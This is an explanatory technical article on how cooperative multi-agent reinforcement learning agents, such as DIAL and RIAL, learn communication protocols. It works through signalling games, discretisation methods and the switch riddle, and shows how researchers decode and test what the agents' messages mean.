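# Decoding the communication protocols that cooperative AI agents learn in small benchmark tasks

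## What is a learned protocol, and what counts as decoding one?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent has its own observations and actions. In the cooperative version, all agents receive the same reward. A designer can also give them a channel that sends one agent's output to another, with some limit on what it can carry. The designer does not specify what the signals mean, so if the agents come to use them, they have learned a code of their own.

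Much of the work on learned protocols goes back to a handful of systems. Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), from 2016, produces agents that exchange bits. Its best-known test is the switch riddle, in which prisoners can communicate only through a light switch. CommNet, from the same year, lets agents exchange vectors of numbers. TarMAC, from 2019, adds a way for a receiver to weight messages from different senders. Researchers have built such systems faster than they have learned to interpret them. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called interpretability "anecdotal" in their field, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still describes the interpretation of emergent messages as not extensively studied.

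### The cooperative setting

The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each time-step the environment is in some state that no agent sees in full. Each agent receives a private observation, which carries some information about the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the whole team one reward. A single observation is often a poor guide to the state, so an agent usually does better if it remembers its history, the record of what it has observed and done so far (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). The agent learns a policy, which maps histories to actions.

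*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DIAL, divides each agent's choice into an environment action, which affects the world, and a message to other agents. The message has no direct effect on the world or the reward, so it can increase the reward only if another agent acts better after receiving it. Foerster and colleagues hold that agents have an incentive to communicate only when a task combines multiple agents with partial observability, because a useful message needs a recipient who doesn't already know what it conveys.

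If messages were instant, noiseless and carried no penalty, each agent could send its full observation at every step, and Amato points out that in theory no policy does better. A narrow channel forces the agents to select which information to send, and that selection is most of what someone decoding the protocol wants to find out. Agents can also inform one another through actions that the others observe, and anyone who records only the messages will miss that information.

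Some agents learn Q-values. A Q-value is an estimate of the total reward still to come if the agent takes a certain action after a certain history and chooses well from then on, and the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. Other agents learn by policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters of the agent's neural network directly so that actions that led to high reward become more probable. In both cases, the agent's network can be recurrent, which means it passes a set of internal numbers, its hidden state, from each time-step to the next. The hidden state serves as a compressed memory of the agent's history, and the agent learns how to encode that history without a person choosing the format.

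Many of these systems follow a scheme that Foerster and colleagues call centralised learning with decentralised execution. The agents may share information freely during training, but afterwards they can communicate only through the channel. This suits, for example, robots that learn in a simulator before deployment. The scheme also permits parameter sharing, in which all agents run copies of one network and differ only in their inputs and the memory they build up from them. Foerster and colleagues also give each copy its own index number as an input, which allows the copies to take on different roles. Parameter sharing is convenient for decoding because one set of weights contains both the rule for sending and the rule for receiving.

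### Two rules that have to match

Foerster and colleagues describe protocols as mappings from an agent's history to the messages it sends. That covers the sender only, and a message has no practical meaning until the other side does something with it. An older tradition, which starts with the philosopher David Lewis, builds in the response. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) explains his "signalling system" as a mapping from states of the world to signals and from signals to responses, and adds that researchers now also call this a communication protocol. For agents with memory, both mappings need histories in them. A protocol is therefore a pair of rules:

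- message = σ(sender's history)
- action = ρ(message, receiver's own history)

Decoding a protocol means stating σ and ρ, or some part of them, in terms that a person can follow and check.

The smallest interesting case has one sender, one receiver and one bit. A light is red or green with equal probability. The sender sees the light. The receiver does not see it, gets a 0 or a 1 from the sender, and must name the colour. Both agents earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, sets out the same game in abstract form, with two states, two messages and two acts, and gives its two perfect codes:

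| | Light is red | Light is green | Receiver gets 0 | Receiver gets 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | send 0 | send 1 | name red | name green |
| Code B | send 1 | send 0 | name green | name red |

Both agents earn 1 in every round when they use the same code, whether A or B. If only the sender switches from code A to code B, it sends 1 for a red light, which the receiver still answers with "green", and 0 for a green light, which the receiver still answers with "red". Every answer is wrong, so each agent earns 0. The same happens if only the receiver switches. This is worse than having no channel, because a receiver that ignores the bit and always answers "red" earns ½ on average.

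The sender has four fixed rules (code A, code B, always 0, always 1) and the receiver has four corresponding ones, which makes sixteen pairs. Two pairs earn 1, two earn 0, and the other twelve, in which the sender, the receiver or both always do the same thing, earn ½. These pairs show why a protocol is hard to learn. Changing the sender's rule doesn't affect the reward while the receiver ignores the bit, and the receiver gains nothing by using the bit while the sender never varies it. Foerster and colleagues describe the same problem in larger tasks, where a useful message brings reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly, and otherwise training discourages the sender from repeating it.

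Chance breaks the tie between the two codes. Freeborn pictures each agent's rule as a set of urns. The sender has one urn for red and one for green, each with a ball marked 0 and a ball marked 1. The receiver has an urn for each message, with a ball for each answer. Both agents draw a ball, and after a success each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from. Suppose that in the first success the light is red, the sender sends 0 and the receiver answers "red". The probability of sending 0 on red then rises from ½ to ⅔, which makes code A more likely to develop. If the sender had sent 1 instead, that success would have favored code B.

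Code B is a relabelling of code A, which means that it swaps the meanings of the signals without changing the reward. A 1 therefore has a meaning only for a particular pair of agents from a particular training run. Researchers can show this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs. If each run settles on code A or code B with equal probability, a sender from one run and a receiver from another share a code half the time and earn ½ on average, the same as guessing. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a driving example in which robots from separate training runs have learned at random to swerve left or right, and crash half the time when they meet. The problem is still current, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) traces the difficulty of working with unfamiliar partners to tasks that have several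 equivalent but incompatible best solutions.

Relabelling also limits what we can learn by measuring information. Under either code, each message carries one bit about the light, because it raises the probability of one colour from ½ to 1, and log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1. A reader can therefore tell from this figure that the message is about the colour, but not which colour a 0 stands for.

### Four strengths of claim

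People can mean different things when they report that they have decoded a protocol. Their claims fall into four levels, from weakest to strongest, and the colour game can illustrate each.

1. Correlation: the message varies with something the sender saw. Over many rounds, the bit is 0 more often on red than on green.
2. Prediction: a written rule gives the messages and the actions, including those in rounds that the reader did not use to write it. The reader writes down code A, and new rounds fit it.
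3. Intervention: changing the message, with everything else fixed, changes the receiver's action as the rule predicts. The light is red, the sender outputs a 0, an experimenter delivers a 1, and the receiver names green.
4. Location: the reader can point to the weights that carry out the rule, and show that they do.

An agent's messages can correlate with its actions while having little or no effect on the other agent, as *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed with matrix games. In each round, both agents saw newly drawn payoff tables, sent each other a message, and then acted at the same time. With two actions per player, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action (a measure of how far one predicts the other) was about 0.20, compared with roughly 0.001 for random messages. Lowe and colleagues then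 trained new agents, replacing every message with a random one before delivery so that it could not help either agent, and the mutual information was still 0.20. They also tested agents whose messages were delivered unchanged. In 89.3 per cent of two-action games and 99.9 per cent of eight-action games, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's action.

This happened because the same layers fed the action output and the message output, so features that separated the actions also separated the messages. When the outputs had separate networks, the figure fell to 0.03. Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change the receiver's behaviour. These agents showed only positive signalling. Their games were not fully cooperative, and the payoff tables made the messages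 redundant, so the result does not show how often this happens in cooperative tasks. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) still uses the distinction, adapting both measures to language-model agents that exchange internal vectors.

Testing a rule by prediction covers the receiver's half of the protocol too, but a rule can predict well even if the receiver ignores the messages. Suppose the receiver in the colour game can also see the light. It may then name the colour from its own observation and ignore the bit, while the sender still sends 0 for red. Code A would predict every message and every answer, even though no communication takes place. In larger tasks, receivers can often get the same information without the message, because the agents act in one environment and their observations often overlap.

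An intervention can show whether the receiver relies on the message or on the window. The experimenter swaps the 0 for a 1 while keeping the light red and the receiver's view of it unchanged, and a receiver that relies on the window still names red. Lowe and colleagues warn against removing the channel after training, because a neural network can fail on any unfamiliar input, even if the messages held nothing useful. A message that the sender produces in other situations is a fairer substitute. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It selects states in which the sender emits a particular message, replaces that message with a shuffled one, and measures the change in the receiver's action probabilities. It concludes that the test identifies a local effect within the designed game, which does not establish that the symbol has a meaning a person could interpret.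 Showing that requires a rule that predicts which action each swap will produce, and swaps across the whole range of situations that the rule covers.

Unlike the claims discussed so far, a claim about where a network holds information requires looking inside the network. Poupart and colleagues describe one general approach, circuit analysis, which examines the pathways between a network's components, usually neurons or attention heads. A related approach is called causal abstraction. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026) summarises it as an alignment between the variables in a hypothesis and the internal states of a network, which experimenters test by interchange. In the colour game, the experimenter would run the receiver once on a 0 and once on a 1, then copy the few internal numbers that supposedly hold the received bit from the second run into the first. If the answer changes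 from red to green, and copying other numbers leaves it unchanged, that is good evidence of where the network holds the bit. Whether anyone has fully tested a learned protocol this way is a separate question.

### Putting the rule in the network's place

The substitution test is a blunter check of whether the written rule is enough to do the task. The reader turns the rule into a short program, replaces the networks with it, and compares the team's reward with the reward the networks got. Policy distillation, which replaces a trained network with a simpler model, is similar. Poupart and colleagues object that distillation takes a lot of computation and that extracting readable policies scales poorly to complex models, which is less of a worry in a game with one-bit messages.

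Substitution reveals errors that can be missed when a rule's prediction score is good. Suppose a rule gives the right message 95 per cent of the time in a task of twenty steps. If the errors are independent, a program following the rule will complete an episode without a wrong message only about 36 per cent of the time. If one wrong message ruins an episode, the reward will drop accordingly.

The test has a weakness too, because it can't detect a relabelling of the messages. If the agents use code A and the reader mistakenly writes down code B, a program that plays both parts by code B still earns 1 in every round, as the networks did, even though the decoding is wrong about every message. Replacing one agent at a time exposes the mistake, because a code-B sender paired with the original receiver earns 0. Checking the rule against the recorded messages also exposes it.

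For this reason, a protocol is fully interpretable only if one short written rule predicts both the messages and the responses to them, and achieves the team's reward when it replaces the networks. The rule must be short because otherwise, for any agents with fixed rules, a table listing the message and action for every possible history would qualify, even if it were too long for anyone to follow. An agent with three possible observations per step, for example, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible observation histories after ten steps. The colour game's table has only four entries, so it can serve as the rule itself, but in a longer game the reader has to find a pattern that compresses the table, and such a pattern may not exist.

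## How does differentiable inter-agent learning produce messages that can be read?

An analyst can list an agent's messages in a table only if they come from a small set, such as 0 and 1. But neural networks output real numbers and learn through small adjustments to them, so they are hard to train through a channel that carries only bits. Foerster and colleagues proposed two methods. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), an agent chooses its message the way it chooses an action. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), agents send each other real numbers during training and bits afterwards, and noise on the channel during training prepares them for the change.

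### RIAL: the message as an action

Each RIAL agent has a recurrent network that takes in, at every step, the agent's observation, the message that others sent at the previous step, and the agent's own last action and message. The network outputs one Q-value for each environment action and one for each possible message. The agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest Q-values, but sometimes picks at random to explore. Scoring actions and messages separately keeps the network small. An agent with ten actions and sixteen messages needs 26 outputs, instead of the 160 it would need to score every combination.

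The agent then compares the Q-value of each choice with a target, which is the reward it received plus the highest Q-value at the next step. The difference is called the temporal-difference error, and training adjusts the network to reduce its square. Foerster and colleagues turned off experience replay, the common practice of training again on stored episodes, because the other agents keep changing, so old episodes show their outdated behavior.

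RIAL's messages are discrete from the first episode, so they don't need rounding later, but the sender gets weak feedback. A useful message earns no reward until the receiver understands it, and the error reflects only the message sent, not how a different one would have done. Sharing parameters doesn't fix this, because each agent's error still stops at its own inputs and doesn't reach the other agent.

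### DIAL: the receiver's error reaches the sender

During training, DIAL connects the sender's message output directly to the receiver's input, so the two networks form one calculation. Backpropagation works backwards from the error through every operation that led to it. It computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Because the networks are connected, backpropagation can continue past the receiver's input and compute these values for the sender's parameters too.

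One update runs as follows:

1. The agents play an episode. At each step, every agent's network outputs Q-values for the environment actions and a raw number *m* (or several) as its message. The agent uses the Q-values to pick an action. The message skips this selection and goes to the discretise/regularise unit (DRU), which turns *m* into the delivered message *m̂*. The other agents receive *m̂* at the next step.
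2. When the episode ends, the algorithm goes back through it from the last step to the first. For each agent and step it computes the temporal-difference error ΔQ, much as in RIAL, and the gradient of ΔQ² for that agent's network.
3. For each message, it computes how the receivers' squared errors at the next step would change if *m̂* were slightly higher.
4. It adds the message's later effects. A message can alter what the receivers themselves send, which alters errors further on. Because the algorithm works backwards, it already has the slopes for those later messages and only has to multiply them by the effect of *m̂* on each.
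5. It multiplies the total by the slope of the DRU, and then by the slopes of *m* with respect to the sender's parameters. This gives the sender's share of the gradient.
6. It adds up all the gradients and changes the parameters once. At regular intervals it also copies them into a second, frozen network that supplies the targets for ΔQ.

In the colour game, suppose the light is red and the receiver answers "green", expecting a reward of 0.6 but getting 0. Suppose also that the receiver's Q-value for "green" rises by 0.5 for each unit of *m̂*. The squared error is 0.6² = 0.36, and its slope with respect to the message is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. Because the slope is positive, the update lowers the number that the sender gives for red, which makes the receiver less inclined to answer "green". The sender therefore learns which way to change its message, whereas a RIAL sender would learn only that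 its message earned nothing.

DIAL also needs fewer outputs for a large set of messages. It can write sixteen messages as four bits, whereas RIAL needs sixteen Q-values.

### How noise turns numbers into bits

The DRU works differently in training and in use:

- in training: *m̂* = Logistic(N(*m*, σ))
- in use: *m̂* = 1 if *m* > 0, and 0 otherwise

N(*m*, σ) is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation σ. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The rule for use would not work in training because its slope is 0 on both sides of zero, so step 5 would multiply the whole gradient by 0.

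Without noise, training would not push the sender toward messages that stay distinct after rounding. It could send 0.2 for one meaning and 0.4 for another, and the receiver could learn to tell them apart perfectly, but rounding would turn both into 1.

With σ = 2, if a sender uses −0.5 and 0.5 for its two meanings, the noise gives the number the wrong sign about 40 per cent of the time. If it uses −6 and 6, this happens about once in 700 messages. The logistic function also reduces the effect of noise when *m* is far from 0. When *m* is 0, noise of one standard deviation either way moves the delivered message between 0.12 and 0.88, but when *m* is 6 the same noise moves it only between 0.98 and nearly 1. The receiver makes fewer errors when the two numbers are further apart, so the gradient moves them further apart.

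Foerster and colleagues plotted the values of *m* that DIAL agents produced in the switch riddle at three points in training. Without noise, the values clustered around the centre. With noise of σ = 2, they split into two groups, and rounding a value from either group changes it little. The researchers report that noise was essential for successful training.

The size of σ determines how many different values can get through. The sender has to space values far enough apart to be distinguished despite the noise, but it can't spread them out indefinitely because the logistic function turns both 10 and 20 into almost exactly 1. The paper's appendix makes a first estimate by taking the usable range of *m* to be about 10 wide, where the logistic output lies between 0.01 and 0.99, and requiring distinct values to be six standard deviations apart. With σ = 2, it concludes that "only two bits" fit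 in this range. This probably should have read two *values*, since two bits means four values, and four values spaced 12 apart need a range of 36.

The fuller calculation in the appendix supports that reading. It works out the distribution of delivered messages for each *m*, and counts two values of *m* as distinguishable when the ranges of messages they are likely to produce don't overlap. For σ above 2, only two values can be distinguished, which is one bit. The default, σ = 2, is right at this boundary.

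The amount of noise a task needs depends on how much the agents could gain by sending more than one bit. Foerster and colleagues tested this in a game in which two agents must tell each other a digit from 0 to 9, which takes four bits, by sending one bit per step. When the game was long enough for only one bit, the agents could earn more in training by hiding extra information in the real-valued message, but rounding destroyed that information. At σ = 0.5, the reward after rounding was about 0.7 of the training reward. When the game was long enough for four bits, the ratio rose above 1 with the same noise. The channel never behaved as a single bit without noise, but did at every game length once there was enough. The ratio is a useful check for anyone decoding such agents, because a large drop in reward after rounding means that the recorded bits are a damaged version of the code the agents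 learned.

### The toy game

Foerster and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why DIAL should learn some protocols more easily than RIAL. Agent 1 sees a random bit s₁ and sends one bit. Agent 2 sees another random bit s₂ and chooses action a₂, which is 1 or 2. The reward is

r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂)

so the agents earn +1 when the sum is even and −1 when it is odd. Agent 2 can always make the sum even if it knows s₁. The last column of the table is an invented example, used below, of how steeply an untrained receiver's Q-value for a₂ might rise with the message.

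| s₂ | a₂ | Reward if s₁ = 0 | Reward if s₁ = 1 | Slope of Q (example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | 0.1 |

In RIAL, while the receiver acts at random, all four rows are equally likely and each reward column averages 0. The sender's Q-values also start near 0, so its expected error is 0 − 0 = 0 for either message, and its updates don't favor either message on average.

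In DIAL, the sender's gradient is the average of

(Q − r) × (slope of Q with respect to *m*) × (slope of *m* with respect to the parameters)

The rewards still average 0, but each one now has a different weight. With Q near 0 and s₁ = 0, multiplying the rewards by the example slopes gives 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4, or 0.1 per row. The minus sign in front of *r* makes the gradient −0.1, and because training moves against the gradient, the message for s₁ = 0 goes up. For s₁ = 1 every reward changes sign, so the message goes down, and the sender begins to send different numbers for its two observations. If the signs of the receiver's slopes had happened to be reversed, the agents would have started towards the relabelled code.

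The argument does not guarantee that DIAL will succeed. The terms still cancel if all four slopes are equal, or if s₂ and a₂ each add a fixed amount to the slope. DIAL needs a receiver that already responds to the message in a slightly lopsided way, which a randomly initialised network will usually do. The argument also does not prove that RIAL must fail. RIAL's error is zero on average, but single updates are not zero, so a lucky run of rewards can break the tie, as one early success does in Freeborn's urns. Foerster and colleagues report no training runs on the toy game. In a related game with coloured digits, DIAL did much better than RIAL, but in the switch riddle with three prisoners both learned an optimal policy.

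### Other ways to train with discrete messages

Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared the DRU with four alternatives and found that none was best in every task. A year later, the group extended the comparison to harder tasks (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023, *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*). In both studies the receiver's gradient trains the sender, as in DIAL, and only the discretisation method differs:

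- The straight-through estimator (STE) rounds the message during training as well, but computes the gradient as if no rounding had taken place.
- Gumbel-softmax (GS) treats the bit as a random choice whose probabilities the sender sets. In training it replaces that choice with a smooth approximation, which has a usable slope.
- ST-DRU adds the DRU's noise and then rounds, so the receiver gets real bits from the start. The gradient is that of the ordinary DRU.
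- ST-GS does the same for Gumbel-softmax.

In the matrix tasks, every agent gets a number, broadcasts one message, and then says whether all the numbers were the same. They are the same half the time, and the team earns one point for each correct agent. The simple version has three agents and four possible numbers. The complex version has five agents and 256 possible numbers, so each message needs eight bits. In the error task, ten agents get a 0 or a 1 and send three bits, and half the time the channel flips one. In the speaker–listener task, one agent sees which of three landmarks is the target and the other has to go there. Scores are negative because they depend on the distance to the target, and closer to zero is better. The researchers ran this task with both Q-learning and COMA, a policy-gradient method. The table gives average scores over the last tenth of training, from five runs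 each.

| Task | DRU | STE | GS | ST-DRU | ST-GS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matrix (maximum 3) | 2.92 | 3.00 | 2.69 | 2.94 | 2.91 |
| Complex matrix (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| Flipped bits (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
| Speaker–listener, Q-learning | −22.3 | −32.2 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |
| Speaker–listener, COMA | −13.1 | −23.5 | −14.1 | −13.3 | −15.2 |

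STE has no noise, which helped it in the complex matrix task. It came close to the maximum score after about 5,000 training iterations, before the other methods had begun to improve. Vanneste and colleagues traced the other methods' delay to the size of the raw messages. The messages' average distance from zero stayed below 0.5 with STE, but had to grow to about 1.8 with the DRU before the agents could communicate reliably. Foerster and colleagues saw the same outward push in the riddle. But when the channel flipped bits, STE scored 5.14 out of 10, the same as guessing. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that the noise in the other methods also helps agents explore different codes.

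They recommend ST-DRU as the only method that never failed. It was clearly better than the DRU in a version of the speaker–listener task with several listeners (−19.5 against −29.3). But saying it never failed is a little generous, because with Q-learning in the ordinary version of the task it scored −30.0, not far from STE's −32.2 and well behind the DRU.

*Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) uses noise differently. The sender adds random noise to its number, rounds the result to an integer and sends it. The receiver has the same random number generator, so it can subtract the same noise. Mathematically, the receiver gets the original number plus independent noise, so the gradient passes through without distortion. In a hard pursuit task, two systems trained this way had success rates more than 155 and 75 per cent higher than with STE, although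 the confidence intervals in the hardest tasks were wide. An analyst would also have to record the noise, because the same number can be sent as either of two neighbouring integers.

The most recent comparison is less favourable to DIAL. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) compared several methods using the same two-bit channel and the same policy-gradient training, with 25 runs each. In the easier task, a drone sees which of four sectors holds the goal and a ground vehicle must drive there. RIAL and ST-DRU each succeeded in 99.8 per cent of episodes, the DRU in 99.1 per cent, and a version of DIAL that replaces each message with the nearest entry in a learned codebook in 98.3 per cent. These scores are all so close to 100 per cent that the ranking means little. In a harder task, two robot arms move an object and only one agent knows the target. RIAL reached 69 per cent,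 the codebook version of DIAL 56 per cent, and agents without a channel 49 per cent. Only RIAL did significantly better than agents without a channel. A hand-written sender reached 94 per cent with the same two bits, so the channel's capacity does not explain the lower scores.

This is good evidence against treating the toy game as proof that RIAL can never learn, although their RIAL doesn't use Foerster and colleagues' original Q-learning. *CtD* (2026) still leaves messages learned by reinforcement out of its experiments because they had done worse in referential games, where a receiver must pick out the item that a sender describes. When Chauhan and Bera started some runs of their codebook method with a receiver that had already learned the hand-written code, success rose from 56 to 86 per cent. The agents could use a good protocol over that channel but had trouble finding one. That fits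 the toy game, in which DIAL's sender gets a useful gradient only from a receiver that already responds to its messages.

### A finite table without meanings

When the channel carries only bits, an analyst can give a trained sender each possible input and record the messages in a table. Vanneste and colleagues did this for the task with flipped bits. With the DRU and ST-DRU, the messages for 0 and 1 stayed distinct whichever bit the channel flipped. With STE, both numbers had the same message, which explains why the agents did no better than guessing. With GS and ST-GS, the messages overlapped somewhat because these methods remain random after training, so each entry in the table is a set of probabilities.

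That table was easy to interpret because there were only two inputs and the researchers knew that the agents had to communicate them. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) describes agents with sixteen possible messages. A clustering analysis sorted the messages into four groups, labelled "target discovery", "obstacle avoidance", "coordination requests" and "status updates". These labels are based on correlation, and they are too coarse to explain how messages in the same group differ. The agents' use of the sixteen messages had an entropy of 3.1 bits, a measure of how varied the messages were, and four labels can account for at most 2 bits of it.

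The same channel can also produce messages that are easy to decode in one run and hard to decode in the next. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) trained agents to describe a ball's elasticity and friction with two symbols, each chosen from five. In 43 of 80 runs, each symbol mostly described one property. In the other 37, the symbols mixed the two properties, so a reader would have to learn the 25 combinations one by one.

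Discrete messages make it easier to predict what agents will do. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained decision trees to imitate drone controllers. The trees matched the controllers' actions 11.6 to 13.6 percentage points more often when the drones exchanged discrete codes than when they used continuous methods such as CommNet and TarMAC. But a tree of depth 15 had about 1,800 decision points, and it took the received codes as inputs without any interpretation of what they meant.

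An analyst may also look for the wrong kind of meaning by labelling messages with what the sender saw. Chauhan and Bera prove that under a tight limit the best message depends on what the receiver stands to gain from its possible actions. Codes from separate runs of their drone task were also incompatible. Success fell from 98 to 14 per cent in cross-play, where agents from different runs are paired, and the best translation between codes that they could construct still left at least 77 per cent of that gap.

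Vanneste and colleagues made their tables smaller by giving each agent a separate message network that took only the current observation as input. In the original DIAL, the message comes from the hidden state, so an agent can send different bits for the same observation, and the table needs a row for every history.

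## What did the agents in the switch riddle tell each other?

For the switch riddle with three prisoners, Foerster and colleagues reduced the full table of histories and messages to six lines.

In the switch riddle, a warden keeps a hundred prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden picks one at random, possibly one who has been picked before, and takes that prisoner to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on and can flip the switch. The prisoner can also announce that everyone has now been in the room. If this is true, all the prisoners go free, and if it is false, they all die. The prisoners can agree on a plan beforehand, but after that they can communicate only through the light.

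With unlimited time, a well-known plan guarantees the prisoners' freedom if the light is off at the start. One prisoner, the counter, is the only one who ever turns the light off. Every other prisoner turns it on exactly once, the first time they find it off. When the counter has turned it off 99 times, everyone has been in the room, and the counter tells the warden. This takes about 10,400 days on average, or more than 28 years, mostly because the counter waits an average of 100 days for each turn in the room.

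In *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) turned the riddle into a benchmark with a time limit. With *n* prisoners, an episode lasts at most 4*n* − 6 days, which is six days for three prisoners and ten for four. The team gets +1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a false one, and 0 if nobody announces anything in time. Three prisoners who follow the counter plan, the textbook answer, would go free within six days only 17 per cent of the time, so agents need a different plan to score well.

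That paper, from February 2016, describes DDRQN, the forerunner of RIAL and DIAL. A DDRQN agent in the room can choose "On", "Off", "Tell" or "None". In the DIAL paper, from May, the agent chooses only between "Tell" and "None", and the switch becomes a separate one-bit message that only the next day's visitor receives. For both systems, the researchers sampled 1,000 episodes with three trained prisoners and drew a decision tree that fits their behaviour.

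### The rule for three prisoners

This is the tree that Foerster and colleagues published for DIAL, written as a table:

| Day | Has the visitor been before? | Light on arrival | What the visitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Ignored | Turns it on |
| 2 | Yes | Ignored | Turns it off |
| 2 | No | Ignored | Turns it on |
| 3 or later | Yes | Ignored | Leaves it alone |
| 3 or later | No | Off | Turns it on |
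| 3 or later | No | On | Tells the warden |

From the end of day two, "off" means that one prisoner has been in the room and "on" means that two have. A newcomer who finds the light on must be the third, and tells the warden. One bit is enough because the third prisoner ends the game, so while the game is still running, only one or two prisoners can have been in the room.

Suppose the warden picks A, A, B, A and C:

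| Day | Visitor | Light on arrival | Action | Light afterwards | Prisoners who have visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, new | Ignored | Turns it on | On | 1 |
| 2 | A, been before | On | Turns it off | Off | 1 |
| 3 | B, new | Off | Turns it on | On | 2 |
| 4 | A, been before | On | Leaves it alone | On | 2 |
| 5 | C, new | On | Tells the warden | – | 3 |

C's announcement is correct and the team earns 1.

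Each prisoner has to remember whether they have been in the room before and whether it is day one, day two or later. The day matters because the light is on after day one, when only one prisoner has visited. If B came for the first time on day two and applied the rule for day three, B would tell the warden too early and the team would lose. The agents can count the days because each agent's network runs every day, even when its prisoner is in the cell.

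The rule is more complicated than it needs to be. The first visitor could leave the light off. From then on, a newcomer would turn it on if it was off and tell if it was on, and everyone else would leave it alone. This simpler rule earns exactly the same reward, and the prisoners would only need to know whether it was day one. But training doesn't reward agents for using a simple code, so it didn't favor this one.

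### Which position means which?

Both papers are inconsistent about what the switch means. In the text of the DDRQN paper, Foerster and colleagues write that "on" means one previous visitor and "off" means two, but the caption under the paper's tree reverses this. The DIAL paper repeats the wording of the earlier text, but "on" means two visitors in its tree and in its example episode, where the light stays on after two prisoners have visited and the third tells the warden.

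The two differ only in their labels, but only one is right for any particular team. Suppose C were replaced by a program that had the switch positions the wrong way round. If the program were the second prisoner to visit, on day three or later, it would find the light off, treat this as a sign that two others had visited, and tell the warden too early.

There are 16 equivalent codes (2⁴), because all the prisoners know what day it is and the team can choose what "on" means separately for each of days two to five. For example, "on" could mean two visitors after day two but one visitor after day three. The light left on day one doesn't matter, because under this rule the visitor on day two ignores it, and nobody sees the light left on day six. If the agents had settled on a code that changed from day to day, an analyst who pooled all the days might have found little relation between the switch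 and the number of visitors. The code that DIAL learned has the same meaning from day two onwards, which makes it much easier to spot.

### Why no rule can do better

The team can't win unless all three prisoners visit within six days. There are 3⁶ = 729 equally likely sequences of visitors. For each prisoner, 2⁶ = 64 of them leave that prisoner out, and three sequences leave out two prisoners at once. The number in which everyone visits is therefore

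729 − 3 × 64 + 3 = 540

The rule achieves the best possible average reward, 540 ÷ 729 = 0.74, because the third prisoner always tells on the day of their first visit and nobody tells too early.

A team that ignores the switch can still do fairly well. If whoever is in the room on day six always tells, the team wins 540 times and loses 189 times, for an average of 351 ÷ 729 = 0.48. A slightly better version earns 0.53, by having that prisoner stay silent if they have already been in the room on four or five of the previous days. (The papers don't give these averages, but they follow from the rules of the game.)

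The switch matters most early on. A prisoner who first visits on day three and can't see the light has a 50 per cent chance of being the third different prisoner to visit. That chance rises to 75 per cent for a first visit on day four, 87.5 per cent on day five and almost 94 per cent on day six, the last day, so a guess then is usually right.

The agents found this rule among a vast number of alternatives. Each day, an agent observes that it is in its cell, in the room with the light off, or in the room with the light on. Over six days this gives 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 possible histories. Foerster and colleagues count four choices for each (tell or not, and send 0 or 1), so one agent has 4¹⁰⁹² possible policies, a number with 658 digits. The real number is smaller because an agent in its cell can't do anything, but it is still huge.

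With four prisoners and ten days, the same formula gives 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² policies per agent. In the first version of the DIAL paper, Foerster and colleagues mistakenly gave this number for the whole team. The published version has the correct team total, 4³⁵⁴²⁸⁸.

### Learning to use the switch

Foerster and colleagues found that the prisoners did poorly when each had its own recurrent Q-network and treated the others as part of the environment. DDRQN makes three changes to this method, and RIAL with shared parameters uses all three. Each agent gets its own last action as an input, because agents sometimes act at random and can't always tell from their observations what they did. All agents share one set of weights, and experience replay is turned off.

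With these changes, teams of three prisoners matched the oracle, which is the best average reward a team could get if it saw the true state of the game. The researchers then removed each change in turn. Without shared weights, the agents essentially failed to learn the task. Without the last action as an input, they did not do much better than telling on the last day. With experience replay turned back on, they had still not reached the optimum after 50,000 episodes.

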